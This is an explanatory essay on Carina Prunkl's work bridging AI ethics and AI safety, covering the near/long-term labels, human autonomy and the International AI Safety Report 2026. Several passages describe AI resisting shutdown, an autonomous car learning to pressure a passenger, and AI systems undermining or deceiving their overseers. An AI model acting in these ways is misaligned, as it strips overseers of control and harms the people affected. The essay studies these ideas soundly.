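# Carina Prunkl on bridging the AI ethics and AI safety communities

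## What divided AI ethics from AI safety, and who is Carina Prunkl?

Carina Prunkl is a philosopher of technology at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science. She studies the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), particularly human autonomy, which is a person's capacity to form their own values and beliefs and act on them. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), she and Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, argued that researchers who worry about AI had divided themselves in the wrong way, with some studying the harms of systems already in use and others the dangers of far more capable systems that nobody had yet built. There was a fair amount of hostility between the two groups.

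The two fields are now usually called AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics is research and advocacy centred on harms from AI systems in use, such as bias, loss of privacy and decisions nobody can be held accountable for. AI safety is research centred on severe risks from very capable AI, including the risk that humans lose control of it. The worst of these are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, calls the difference between the fields "mostly one of emphasis" in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024).

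Both terms also have broader uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* treats superintelligence as one topic in the ethics of AI, alongside privacy and employment. And an engineer can work on AI safety by making self-driving cars safer, without considering human extinction.

### The two sets of concerns before 2020

In the years before 2020, most writers spoke of "near-term" and "long-term" issues instead. Near-term issues included data privacy, algorithmic bias, accidents with self-driving cars and the ethics of autonomous weapons. In one much-discussed case of bias, American courts used software to evaluate offenders, and critics blamed it for harsher sentences for African Americans than for white Americans. Prunkl and Whittlestone noticed that near-term issues tended to be concrete and fairly well understood, and that they mostly arose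 from narrow, specialised systems, such as those hospitals use for diagnosis or police forces use to predict crime.

The first item on the long-term list was superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in every area. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to improve themselves would far surpass human intelligence, and that this would go well only if the machine stayed docile enough to tell people how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the concern at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

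Häggström argues first that it is possible to build a machine that vastly surpasses humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world. Second, unless its makers take great care over its goals, the machine may pursue something other than human welfare. Almost any goal gives it reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, since it can achieve nothing without resources or power, so this could end badly even if nobody builds in malice. By the late 2010s, the list of long-term concerns had grown to include less exotic matters, such as the effect of advanced AI on international security and on the balance of power between states.

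In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute traces how the two lists came into conflict. Early AI researchers expected human-level machines soon. When the machines failed to appear, most of the field turned to narrow, practical systems and came to find talk of the far future embarrassing. Then deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, put AI into products, which gave people present harms to worry about. It also made the old predictions look less silly. Bostrom's book and warnings from celebrities brought the long-term worries a burst of publicity, and a backlash followed.

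### What each camp held against the other

Baum named the two factions "presentists", who hold that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who hold that it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term. Both views are about where attention should go, so a person can hold both without contradiction, and Baum acknowledged that some experts did.

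The main presentist complaint was that concern about superintelligence distracted from present problems. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that hand-wringing over superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", citing the sexism and racism that developers were building into their algorithms. In January 2018 the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna wrote in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* that she often heard superintelligence called a distraction from "the real problem X", where X might be bias, unemployment or privacy.

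Critics also complained that nobody could do useful work on machines that did not exist. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Another AI researcher, Oren Etzioni, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not merit attention. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that AI that far off could merit attention.

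The futurist case against the presentists, as Baum reconstructs it, starts from equality. If all human lives count equally, then future lives count too, and there could be vastly more of them than there are people alive now. The issues that matter most are therefore those that could alter the whole course of civilisation, even if the probability is small. By that standard, a biased sentencing algorithm matters little unless its effects last. Baum saw the irony that the same principle of equality leads one person to fight racial bias and another to pass over it.

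It seems to me that is not how the timing dispute should be read

A futurist might have told Etzioni that someone who cares about people two centuries from now can worry about superintelligence even if it doesn't arrive by 2041. The deeper disagreements were about how much weight to give future people and whether research on a technology can do any good before the technology exists.

### Two proposals for peace

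Baum did not try to settle those questions. He proposed to redraw the factions. "Societalists", in his terms, want AI developed for its effects on society, while "intellectualists" want it developed for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who care about society would then find themselves on the same side, with three projects in common:

- encouraging AI researchers to see benefit to society as part of their job;
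- technical research that makes any AI system, present or future, more beneficial;
- policy that builds expertise and institutions useful for both.

Baum expected it to be easier to persuade people to care about near-term issues, and hoped that norms established around them would last until the AI now considered long-term became near-term. He based that hope on the durability of norms against slavery, racism and sexism, which is at best weak evidence about the habits of computer scientists. His proposal also works only where the interests of the two sides overlap. Krakovna had asked what resources the two efforts might be competing for, starting with media attention, and giving the coalition a new name does not increase the amount of attention available. Baum accepted that societalists would continue to disagree about which impacts to put first, and regarded this as normal politics.

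A year later, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) took a different approach in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers" and called the perceived disconnect between them a mistake. ÓhÉigeartaigh was then executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper gives each community a selfish reason to read the other's work. Long-termists should care about the short term because research directions, policies and collaborations begun now could significantly affect later outcomes, and short-termists could use the long-termists' forecasting and contingency planning.

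Both proposals keep the near/long-term distinction and try to build across it. Prunkl and Whittlestone doubted the distinction itself.

### Prunkl's career and public record

Prunkl came to the subject from physics. The biography for *Human autonomy vs machine autonomy?* (2021), a talk at the British doctoral training centre ART-AI, lists bachelor's and master's degrees in physics from Freie Universität Berlin, then a master's in philosophy of physics and a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford.

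In early 2020, Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which most people in the field associated with long-term concerns. By November, she had joined the founding team of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, according to the institute's *Ethics in AI Seminar* page, while remaining an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute. So she had colleagues in both communities.

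The dates of her later posts are less clear. An undated Utrecht University staff page, *Dr. Carina Prunkl*, lists her as Assistant Professor for Ethics of Technology and the Oxford fellowship as a previous post. Her paper *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, dated August 2023, still carries an Oxford address, so she probably moved to Utrecht after that. A 2025 University of Oxford job notice lists her at the Institute for Ethics in AI again, as co-lead of a project on children's agency. By February 2026 she was at Inria, and she has held a senior research fellowship at the Oxford institute alongside that post.

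Her public record consists of academic papers, a few recordings and one very large collective document. The University of Oxford's *Carina Prunkl* page lists two recordings, both from 2020, a seminar on whether AI threatens human autonomy and a January talk with Allan Dafoe, *2a. AI Governance and Ethics*. The talk contains her most direct spoken remarks on the divide. Near the end she describes "two parallel communities" and almost a rivalry between them over which issues matter more, and says that both could gain from exchanging methods and knowledge. She is presenting her work with Whittlestone, though, and mostly says "we".

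In 2026 she appeared on a podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluation Science Can't Keep Up*. Its chapters range from de-skilling and AI companions to loss of control, but none is about the two communities. She and Stephen Clare were also the lead writers of a collective document, the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), working with chapter leads, a writing group and an international advisory panel. A lead writer shapes such a text, but individual sentences in it shouldn't be taken as her personal opinion. Her direct remarks on the divide are therefore few, and most date from 2020.

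### Three meanings of "connected"

People who want to reconcile AI ethics and AI safety tend to say the two communities' concerns are connected. This can mean at least three things, though Baum, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, and Prunkl and Whittlestone do not separate them in these terms.

It can mean that there is no sharp boundary between the concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of research into what different sectors of society might look like in five to ten years if current trends in AI continue, which belongs to neither camp. This claim is the easiest of the three to establish but the least consequential, because two concerns can differ in important ways even without a sharp boundary between them.

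It can also mean that the concerns share causes and remedies. One such cause is a badly specified goal. In the Oxford autonomy seminar, *Does AI threaten Human Autonomy?* (2020), Prunkl observed that a video recommendation system may manipulate its users without anyone intending it, because its designers gave the algorithm the wrong goal. AI safety researchers fear the same fault in a much more powerful machine. As for remedies, Baum cites a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on preventing unintended harm from AI systems. The paper is about near-term systems, but Amodei considered the technical problems relevant to long-term AI as well. The same remedy may not work for both, though, because engineers can correct a recommendation system after it has done some damage, whereas the machine that Häggström describes would have reason to stop them.

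Finally, it can mean that present harms could grow into catastrophe. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise, as a research question, how injustices that current algorithms perpetuate might have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. Even irreversible inequality would have to be very severe to count as an existential catastrophe. Baum thought present cases of racial bias might have little long-term effect, but he could still argue for common remedies, because that argument doesn't require present harms to grow. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's advice to long-termists is about research, policy and collaboration that they expect to carry over into the future, rather than about growing harms.

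The difference matters most to someone who cares only about existential risk. Shared remedies would give that person a reason to cooperate with researchers who study biased sentencing software. But the biased software would itself be part of the existential risk only if such problems could grow into a catastrophe.

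## What did Prunkl and Whittlestone argue in 2020?

Prunkl and Whittlestone published their paper in the proceedings of a February 2020 conference in New York on AI, ethics and society. A note on the first page credits them equally. They accept that researchers disagree, sometimes deeply, about which problems of AI matter most, but argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" describe those disagreements badly.

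### Too much in two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" to describe when a problem would arise, but also what kind of AI system causes it, how well anyone understands it, how much is at stake and for how many people, and how long the consequences last. Often "near-term" referred to one of these and "long-term" to another.

Their clearest example comes from *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017) by Miles Brundage, then an AI policy researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Brundage defined short-term issues as those "society is grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced. The first definition depends on timing and the second on how advanced AI is, so an issue can fit neither or both. If a system no more advanced than today's makes a new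 kind of fraud possible in ten years, that fraud is neither short-term nor long-term. If very advanced AI arrived next year, the problems it caused would soon be both.

Brundage called the distinction "not very solid", because advanced AI might come sooner than many people expected and the worst economic problems might come after the safety problems. He still thought it was useful as a first approximation. Prunkl and Whittlestone objected mainly to the prominence it had since gained.

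A few months after their paper came out, Baum deliberately mixed the two standards in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020). He defined near-term AI as AI that exists or has a clear path to deployment, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. He pointed out that, under these definitions, software installed in an American B-52H bomber today could still be flying in the 2050s and would count as near-term AI the whole time. He accepted this odd result because he thought the definitions matched how people talked.

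Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that each label names a cluster of features that tend to go together. They warn that relying on these clusters can lead people who identify with one to misread those in the other, and can obscure differences within each. A researcher might work on present harms because she puts living people first, because she thinks advanced AI is too far off to study, or because she thinks present harms are as grave as anything to come. Evidence that advanced AI was close would give her a strong reason to reconsider if she had thought it too far off, but a much weaker reason if she held one of the other views.

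### The four dimensions

In place of the two labels, they propose four choices that a researcher makes:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to study effects that are fairly certain and well understood, or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study effects of every size, or to give priority to those that may be particularly large.

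All four are matters of degree. They are also not fully independent, since anyone who wants to study only very large effects will probably have to accept some speculation.

Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capabilities and impacts as two possible readings of the word "term", since both relate to time. A long-term issue might be one that comes from future AI, or one whose effects reach far into the future. Certainty and extremity are not tied to time in this way. An accident with an autonomous weapon, for example, could be both extreme and imminent. They therefore treat certainty and extremity as motives for choosing a topic. A researcher might pick biased software because the harm is already visible, or superintelligence because the harm, if it came, would be enormous. As an example of the second motive, they cite the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that preferred, all else equal, to work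 on developments affecting "more people and more deeply".

Capabilities fit this scheme less well than impacts do. Nobody can tell when a system will arrive from how advanced it is, unless they assume that advanced systems are a long way off, which people already disputed. Baum lists six dimensions instead of four and separates chronology from capability, which seems cleaner. He was also trying to clarify the vocabulary, but he uses "impacts" to mean how extreme the effects are, while Prunkl and Whittlestone use it to mean how far off they are.

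### The map

Prunkl and Whittlestone use the two readings of "term" as the axes of a map. The horizontal axis shows capabilities, from current systems on the left to much more advanced ones on the right. The vertical axis shows impacts, from immediate effects at the bottom to distant ones at the top.

Prunkl and Whittlestone put AI Now, a research institute at New York University, in the bottom left corner. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI stretches from left to right, mostly along the top, because it studied the distant effects of both current and advanced systems. Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Whittlestone worked, covers much more of the map. They place their own research mostly in the upper left, which holds the medium- to long-term effects of AI that exists now or will exist fairly soon. They chose that area mainly because other researchers had neglected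 it. They give no method for placing a group, so the map is a sketch. They also say that placing an issue on it requires assumptions about questions nobody can yet answer.

The upper left of the map is easy to overlook under the old labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone's question about irreversible injustice from current algorithms belongs there. They do not work the example through, but suppose that lenders use software that turns down applicants from poor districts. The applicants never build up a credit history, so the next version of the software turns them down too, and later their children.

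On capabilities, this case sits at the far left, because the software is ordinary. On impacts, it sits near the top if the exclusion lasts for generations. Certainty is mixed, because researchers can measure how often the software refuses people now but can only guess whether the pattern would outlast the software, the lenders and every attempt at reform. Extremity is also uncertain, since one small lender would do limited damage, while most of a country's banks and employers together could shut out millions of people. Under the old labels, the case counts as near-term because it is an instance of algorithmic bias, and researchers may never ask whether the damage lasts. Long-term researchers may not look at it, since it involves no advanced AI.

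It is much harder to show that anything in the upper left is irreversible. Brundage thought that most policy decisions about near-term, narrow AI were unlikely to have extremely long-lasting effects in themselves. He valued such work more for the experience it gave people and for policy tools that might carry over. By contrast, the University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* suggests that algorithmic bias, rising unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in much more extreme global inequality. This is a possible mechanism, though several steps are missing and bias is only one part of it.

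The word "long-lasting" is also ambiguous. To a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to the far future, it may mean centuries or even millions of years. If Prunkl and Whittlestone mean decades, a longtermist can agree with everything they write about unjust software and still regard the upper left of the map as someone else's concern. Prunkl and Whittlestone can fairly answer that they were pointing to questions that had gone unasked, and that nobody knows the answers because so few people have looked. But they put no numbers on the impacts axis, except to call five to ten years medium-term, so the longtermist cannot tell from the map whether the disagreement is about facts or only about words.

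### The case for the medium term

The idea that the middle was neglected came largely from legal scholars at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) found one cluster of work on present applications, another on existential risk and a wide gap between them. They noted that current AI is mostly used in decisions that an identifiable person or organisation already makes, such as a doctor, a driver or a company. In the middle range, AI might transform a society without being superintelligent, by taking over things that no single actor does now, such as the coordination that markets provide, while remaining largely under human control.

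The University of Cambridge piece gives a practical reason to look five to fifteen years ahead. Under the Collingridge dilemma, people cannot predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time they can, the effects are often too entrenched to change. Effects five to fifteen years away might be a "sweet spot", close enough to current trends for people to prepare and far enough off that they can still change course.

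The medium term might equally interest nobody, a possibility Baum called a "dead zone", too murky for people who care about present AI and too insignificant for people who care about the long term. He examined four areas and found mixed support for the idea that both camps should care about the medium term. Governance institutions gave the strongest support, because they last. The United Nations Security Council still has the five permanent members it had after the Second World War, and the AI bodies that governments were founding around 2020 might likewise survive until human-level AI arrives. It was much less clear whether AI developers would cooperate over that period. Baum reasoned about what each camp ought to find important given its values, without asking anyone in either camp.

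### Etzioni and Bostrom

Prunkl and Whittlestone use a dispute from 2016 to illustrate how the camps misread each other. Etzioni had argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat to humanity, citing a survey as evidence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the American Association for AI sent 193 of its fellows one question, asking when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

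That November, Dafoe and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody had asked the fellows about a threat. Etzioni had inferred their view from the dates they gave, reasoning that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Bostrom had written that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he suspected that the typical expert forecast gave too little weight to late dates. In a survey that Bostrom cited, respondents were asked about danger, and more than half saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity.

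So the two men could have agreed on a date and still disagreed about what to do. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the dispute was more about how much the risk matters (importance) and whether work on it today can achieve anything (tractability). This seems right, though timing still affects tractability, because safety research done fifty years early may concern the wrong kind of machine.

The case is weaker evidence that the labels do harm. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest only that picturing two camps may lead people to make unfounded assumptions about each other. If Dafoe and Russell are right, Etzioni misdescribed Bostrom's book, and it isn't obvious that better vocabulary would have helped. In his published response, Etzioni conceded that the media had misrepresented Bostrom, insisted that claims about risk should rest on data, and said time would settle the remaining differences.

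### What researchers believe underneath

Prunkl and Whittlestone trace people's priorities to both normative and empirical beliefs. The normative beliefs concern what we ought to care about, such as whether we owe more to people alive today than to people who will live later, and whether we should help the worst off first. On empirical questions, researchers disagree about how fast AI will progress, whether it will progress in jumps, how severe a given harm would be, and whether anyone can forecast or influence events far in the future.

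Andrew Ng's remark about Mars expresses the last of these doubts. In the 2015 version that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, Ng points out that nobody has been to Mars yet and asks how anyone could "productively worry" about overcrowding there. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison in March 2016, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He granted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about, and he didn't object to other people starting committees on the subject, though he didn't want to sit on one. An answer to Ng would therefore need to give an example of useful work that someone could do now, rather than describe the catastrophe at greater length.

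Prunkl and Whittlestone write that someone who puts the worst off first is likely to work on fairness or social justice, whatever they think about certainty and extremity. This can be true of most people who hold that belief, but a moral principle determines a research topic only in combination with beliefs about the facts. Someone who puts the worst off first might also count future people equally, think that dying is worse than being disadvantaged, and believe that some AI catastrophes would lead to long-lasting tyranny with vast numbers of victims. Their concern for the worst off would then be a reason to work on reducing existential risk.

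### What the paper can settle

Prunkl and Whittlestone end with three recommendations. Researchers should say what they mean by "near-term" or "long-term", and in particular whether they are talking about capabilities or impacts. They should state the assumptions behind their priorities. They should also try to understand the motives of people with other priorities, and use conferences, workshops and journals to debate their differences. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite Parson and colleagues as a model of openness for explaining that they chose the middle range because it suited their expertise in law and policy and received less attention, not because they thought other topics unimportant. Prunkl and Whittlestone give more qualified praise to the research agenda of the Centre for the Governance of AI, in which Allan Dafoe states that he focuses on extreme risks, because they would have liked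 him to explain more of his reasoning.

These requests are modest and sensible, but they would not end the conflict. Prunkl and Whittlestone say that working on extreme problems and working on problems that are certain are "somewhat in tension", and that this may be a central driver of the divide. They hope to find topics with fairly high stakes that are also grounded in current trends. Some such topics surely exist, but a funder with one grant to give may still have to choose between a well-documented harm and a speculative catastrophe. Two funders who have read the paper carefully can choose differently, though they will at least know why they disagree.

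The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) welcomed the paper for its "concrete language and tools". It called the divide between the ethics and safety communities artificial, although Prunkl and Whittlestone had written that "quite fundamental disagreements" lay beneath it.

Prunkl and Whittlestone call the whole field "AI ethics and society" and define it as everyone trying to make AI safe and beneficial, and they include technical solutions and computer science. They can therefore answer most of the objection that the name leaves out technical AI safety. But the name still fits technical safety researchers poorly, and none of the three organisations they place on the map is mainly a technical safety laboratory. This gap is awkward in a paper meant to help two communities talk to each other.

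The paper gives real support to only one of the three possible connections between the two sets of concerns, which is that no sharp boundary separates them. All four dimensions are continuous, and the map includes issues where the old labels put none. Prunkl and Whittlestone expect clearer language to lead to more collaboration, but they do not argue that the two sets of concerns share causes or remedies. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* comes closer to making that argument. Prunkl and Whittlestone also do not show how present harms could grow into catastrophe. They offer no mechanism that would make current injustice irreversible, and they do not claim that the result would be an existential risk.

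## Does Prunkl's later work continue the argument?

After the 2020 paper, Prunkl turned to human autonomy, which both communities have reason to care about. A social media company that manipulates its users threatens their autonomy, and so would a machine that took over human decisions entirely. If small losses of autonomy now could add up to a large loss of control later, autonomy might supply the mechanism that the 2020 paper lacked. Prunkl did not make this argument in the papers she wrote alone.

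### Authenticity and agency

In late 2020 Prunkl spoke in the Oxford seminar on autonomy. The University of Oxford's *AI and Autonomy* announced it as a discussion of both positive and negative effects of AI. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, published in 2022 (a later copy is dated August 2023), Prunkl observes that many official guidelines on AI include a promise to protect autonomy, but that the word has different meanings in them. The European Commission's expert group wanted no "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation", while others wanted people to keep their power to decide. A law against online manipulation would not help a passenger who wants to overrule a driverless car, so policymakers need to know which problem they are trying to solve.

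She therefore divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own, and do not come from manipulation or some other distorting influence. Agency means that the person can act on them, which requires meaningful options. Someone whose video feed has drawn them into a conspiracy theory may have plenty of agency but has lost some authenticity. If a biased algorithm denies a patient treatment, her wishes are still her own, but she can't act on them.

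Prunkl lists three threats to authenticity. AI can help manipulators find and exploit weaknesses in how people decide. It can narrow the options people see until they come to prefer what is on offer, which philosophers call adaptive preference formation. And it can deceive people, or shape their beliefs by amplifying conspiratorial content. Against agency she lists four more:

- loss of opportunities, as when racially biased software keeps people from health care;
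- loss of freedom, for example through mass surveillance or military drones;
- loss of the competence to make decisions, if people hand over more and more of them;
- paternalism, where a system overrides people for their own good.

Prunkl calls fully paternalistic AI "mostly future talk". The other six threats do not require AI much more advanced than the systems of 2022. She does not mention existential risk or the long term.

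To tell whether a desire is authentic, Prunkl favours the philosopher John Christman's test of whether the person would feel alienated from it if they reflected on it critically. Researchers cannot learn this only by watching what users do, so she wants them to ask users whether they endorse their own decisions. But a thoroughly manipulated user may endorse everything. Prunkl later partly addressed this problem by noting that Christman also requires the reflection itself to be free of distortion. A recommendation algorithm can distort reflection because users never see the options it has filtered out.

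### Tools and agents

In 2024 Prunkl developed the scheme at greater length. One reason she gave was that researchers and policymakers risk talking past each other when a single word covers several concerns. She and Whittlestone had made much the same complaint about "near-term" and "long-term" in the 2020 paper, though her method carried over more clearly than her subject did.

This time Prunkl did touch on the long-term worries. Guidelines often state that humans should keep the power to decide, and she wanted their writers to say exactly what they feared. They might fear that a superintelligent AI would enslave humanity, or only that a badly designed system would give its operator no way to take back control, or that organisations would build AI into their work in a way that left no room for human decisions. She did not argue that one of these could lead to another. The closest she came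 was to suggest that many recommendations, each harmless, could together change how a member of an ethnic minority sees herself. That effect accumulates within one person's life and is very different from the loss of human control.

She also distinguished between AI systems that act as tools and those that act as agents. Her example of a tool came from a 2014 experiment on Facebook. Researchers filled some users' feeds with mostly negative posts from friends, and those users then wrote more negative posts themselves. The software made the manipulation possible on a large scale, but the researchers had chosen the aim and the method.

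Her example of an agent was a thought experiment from AI safety research. Two self-driving cars follow each other down a narrow lane. Adam, a nervous passenger in the front car, keeps braking, which delays Beatrix in the car behind. He doesn't brake when her car is very close, because he fears a collision. Beatrix's car has the goal of arriving as soon as it safely can, and it learns to tailgate Adam so that he stops braking, although nobody chose that tactic.

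Prunkl added that most real cases are mixed. YouTube used watch time as a proxy for how relevant a video was to viewers, and its algorithm learned to recommend increasingly extreme videos because they kept people watching. The programmers had not asked for extreme videos, but the company had a commercial interest in tolerating them.

Prunkl wanted both rules about how companies may use AI systems and technical work on how those systems behave, because neither is enough on its own if a system is partly tool and partly agent. Her position is probably the best evidence that she continued the argument in her own name, because it gives the two communities a shared problem and a reason to need each other's remedies. However, she did not present it as a contribution to the dispute between them.

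Prunkl was more sceptical of another possible link, between "autonomous" machines and risks to human autonomy. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*, she argued that the idea that people might hand their autonomy over to such machines comes from confusing two meanings of the word. An autonomous machine works without supervision, whereas an autonomous person acts on her own values, so more of one need not mean less of the other.

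### The charge of distraction

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025), which Prunkl co-wrote, restates in formal premises and conclusions three arguments that critics make mostly in the media. Prunkl is the last of its seven authors. She was willing to sign the paper, but she might have written something different alone.

One of the three is the old complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from real, present harms. In the version that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, such talk distracts because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies frame public debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.

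They grant that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the increase, for which ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and they add that more money could pay for work on both present and future harms. They also point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society joined executives in signing the best-known public statement on extinction risk. A critic could drop the claim about investment and still argue that legislators have limited time.

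Swoboda and colleagues also propose understanding existential risk primarily as the risk of human extinction. They know that philosophers usually define it more broadly, but note that the current debate is mostly about extinction. This makes the 2020 argument harder to extend, because lasting inequality, however severe, would not count as an existential catastrophe unless it led to extinction.

### Autonomy in the International AI Safety Report

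Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The 2026 edition has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing group, which includes Prunkl. Its informal reviewers included several people from the earlier debate, among them Whittlestone, Dafoe, Brundage and ÓhÉigeartaigh.

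Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, into three categories:

- Malicious use: people use AI for fraud, manipulation or cyberattacks, or to develop biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions: AI systems produce false or faulty output, or escape human control.
- Systemic risks: widespread use of AI disrupts labour markets or weakens human autonomy.

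These categories group harms by how they come about, so they cut across the old labels. Fake intimate images, a well-documented present harm, are in the same category as biological weapons, and a chatbot inventing a fact is in the same category as loss of control.

In the section on autonomy, Bengio and colleagues distinguish authenticity from agency, citing Prunkl's 2022 paper among other works. They treat competence as underlying both. Prunkl had listed loss of competence only as a threat to agency, but it can also threaten authenticity, since a doctor who no longer understands a scan can't form her own judgement about it.

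Much of their evidence concerns skills. In a study of colonoscopy at several centres, Budzyń and colleagues found that clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after some months of working with it. The study was observational, so a change in the clinicians' patients or workload might explain part of the drop. In a survey of 666 people, those who used AI tools more rated their own critical thinking lower. That could mean AI weakens critical thinking, or that people who think less critically use AI more.

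Other evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily. Beck and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort, and those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. The result about effort is easier to interpret, because experimenters can vary the effort but not what people already think of AI. Researchers had found automation bias in aviation before modern AI, with much simpler machines.

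There is less evidence on authenticity. In one experiment, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. Studies have found conflicting results on whether AI companions, chatbots people use for emotional contact, make users more or less lonely. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be about a million people out of 700 million.

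### From weaker skills to weaker oversight

In a short passage about gaps in the evidence, Bengio and colleagues connect these findings to the control of AI. They write that some researchers argue people with weaker decision-making skills would be worse at overseeing AI systems in critical sectors, and that institutions might become less accountable over time. Harm to individuals might also build up across the economy, politics and society until it passed some threshold. This is close to the idea of accumulative existential risk, that many smaller AI harms could add up to a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative" and say researchers lack methods to measure such effects.

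They cite *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose authors include Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, for the point about oversight, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh for the point about thresholds. All three belonged to the safety report's writing group, so at least some of those involved took the idea seriously.

"Highly speculative" seems fair because the argument depends on several steps. People would have to lose skills through relying on AI, and the loss would have to extend to those who supervise AI systems. The supervisors would then have to miss failures they would once have caught, and their institutions would have to fail to notice or retrain them. The colonoscopy study supports the first step, for one medical procedure. The annotation experiment shows that people let AI errors through, but not that they got worse at catching them over time.

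In their section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues focus on "active" cases, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. They set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer control important functions of society, and refer readers to the autonomy section for a partial discussion of a similar problem. But apart from its short speculative passage, that section is almost entirely about individuals. Passive loss of control is the best candidate for linking present harms to catastrophe, yet it gets little attention in either section.

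Bengio and colleagues make one other link back to autonomy. As people become more attached to AI systems, some may want to remove the restrictions on them for ethical reasons, and might direct a system to escape control. Bengio and colleagues do not say so there, but weaker skills could matter in active cases too, because how good an AI system must be at deception depends on how good its overseers are at noticing it.

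They cite the paper by Swoboda and colleagues, along with several others, for the view that catastrophic loss of control is implausible. A reader who saw only the citation might think Prunkl is a sceptic about existential risk, but she and her co-authors set out the sceptics' arguments in that paper to test them.

Prunkl discussed both subjects when she presented the safety report on the 2026 podcast. According to the Future of Life Institute's chapter list, the episode spends about 17 minutes on autonomy, de-skilling, authenticity and AI companions, and just under five on loss of control. This split is notable because the institute describes its own work as reducing catastrophic and existential risk. The show notes also mention misuse, layered safeguards and signs that AI systems might undermine oversight, but they only list topics, without any account of how she thinks they are related.

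### What the 2026 edition left out

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. They acknowledge in a footnote that the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bias and privacy were commonly listed as near-term issues before 2020, so the narrower scope may suggest that the safety community has refocused the report on its own concerns.

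Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons for the change. The first is that careful analysis is most useful where the science is least developed, because policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. The second is that other bodies assess the broader effects of AI, in particular the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues also cite the declaration from the Bletchley summit, which singled out safety risks from frontier AI but also recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

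This looks more like a division of labour than a return of the old split. Bengio and colleagues still cover present harms, including scams, fake images and loneliness among chatbot users. They also state what they cover and why, as Prunkl and Whittlestone had asked researchers to do.

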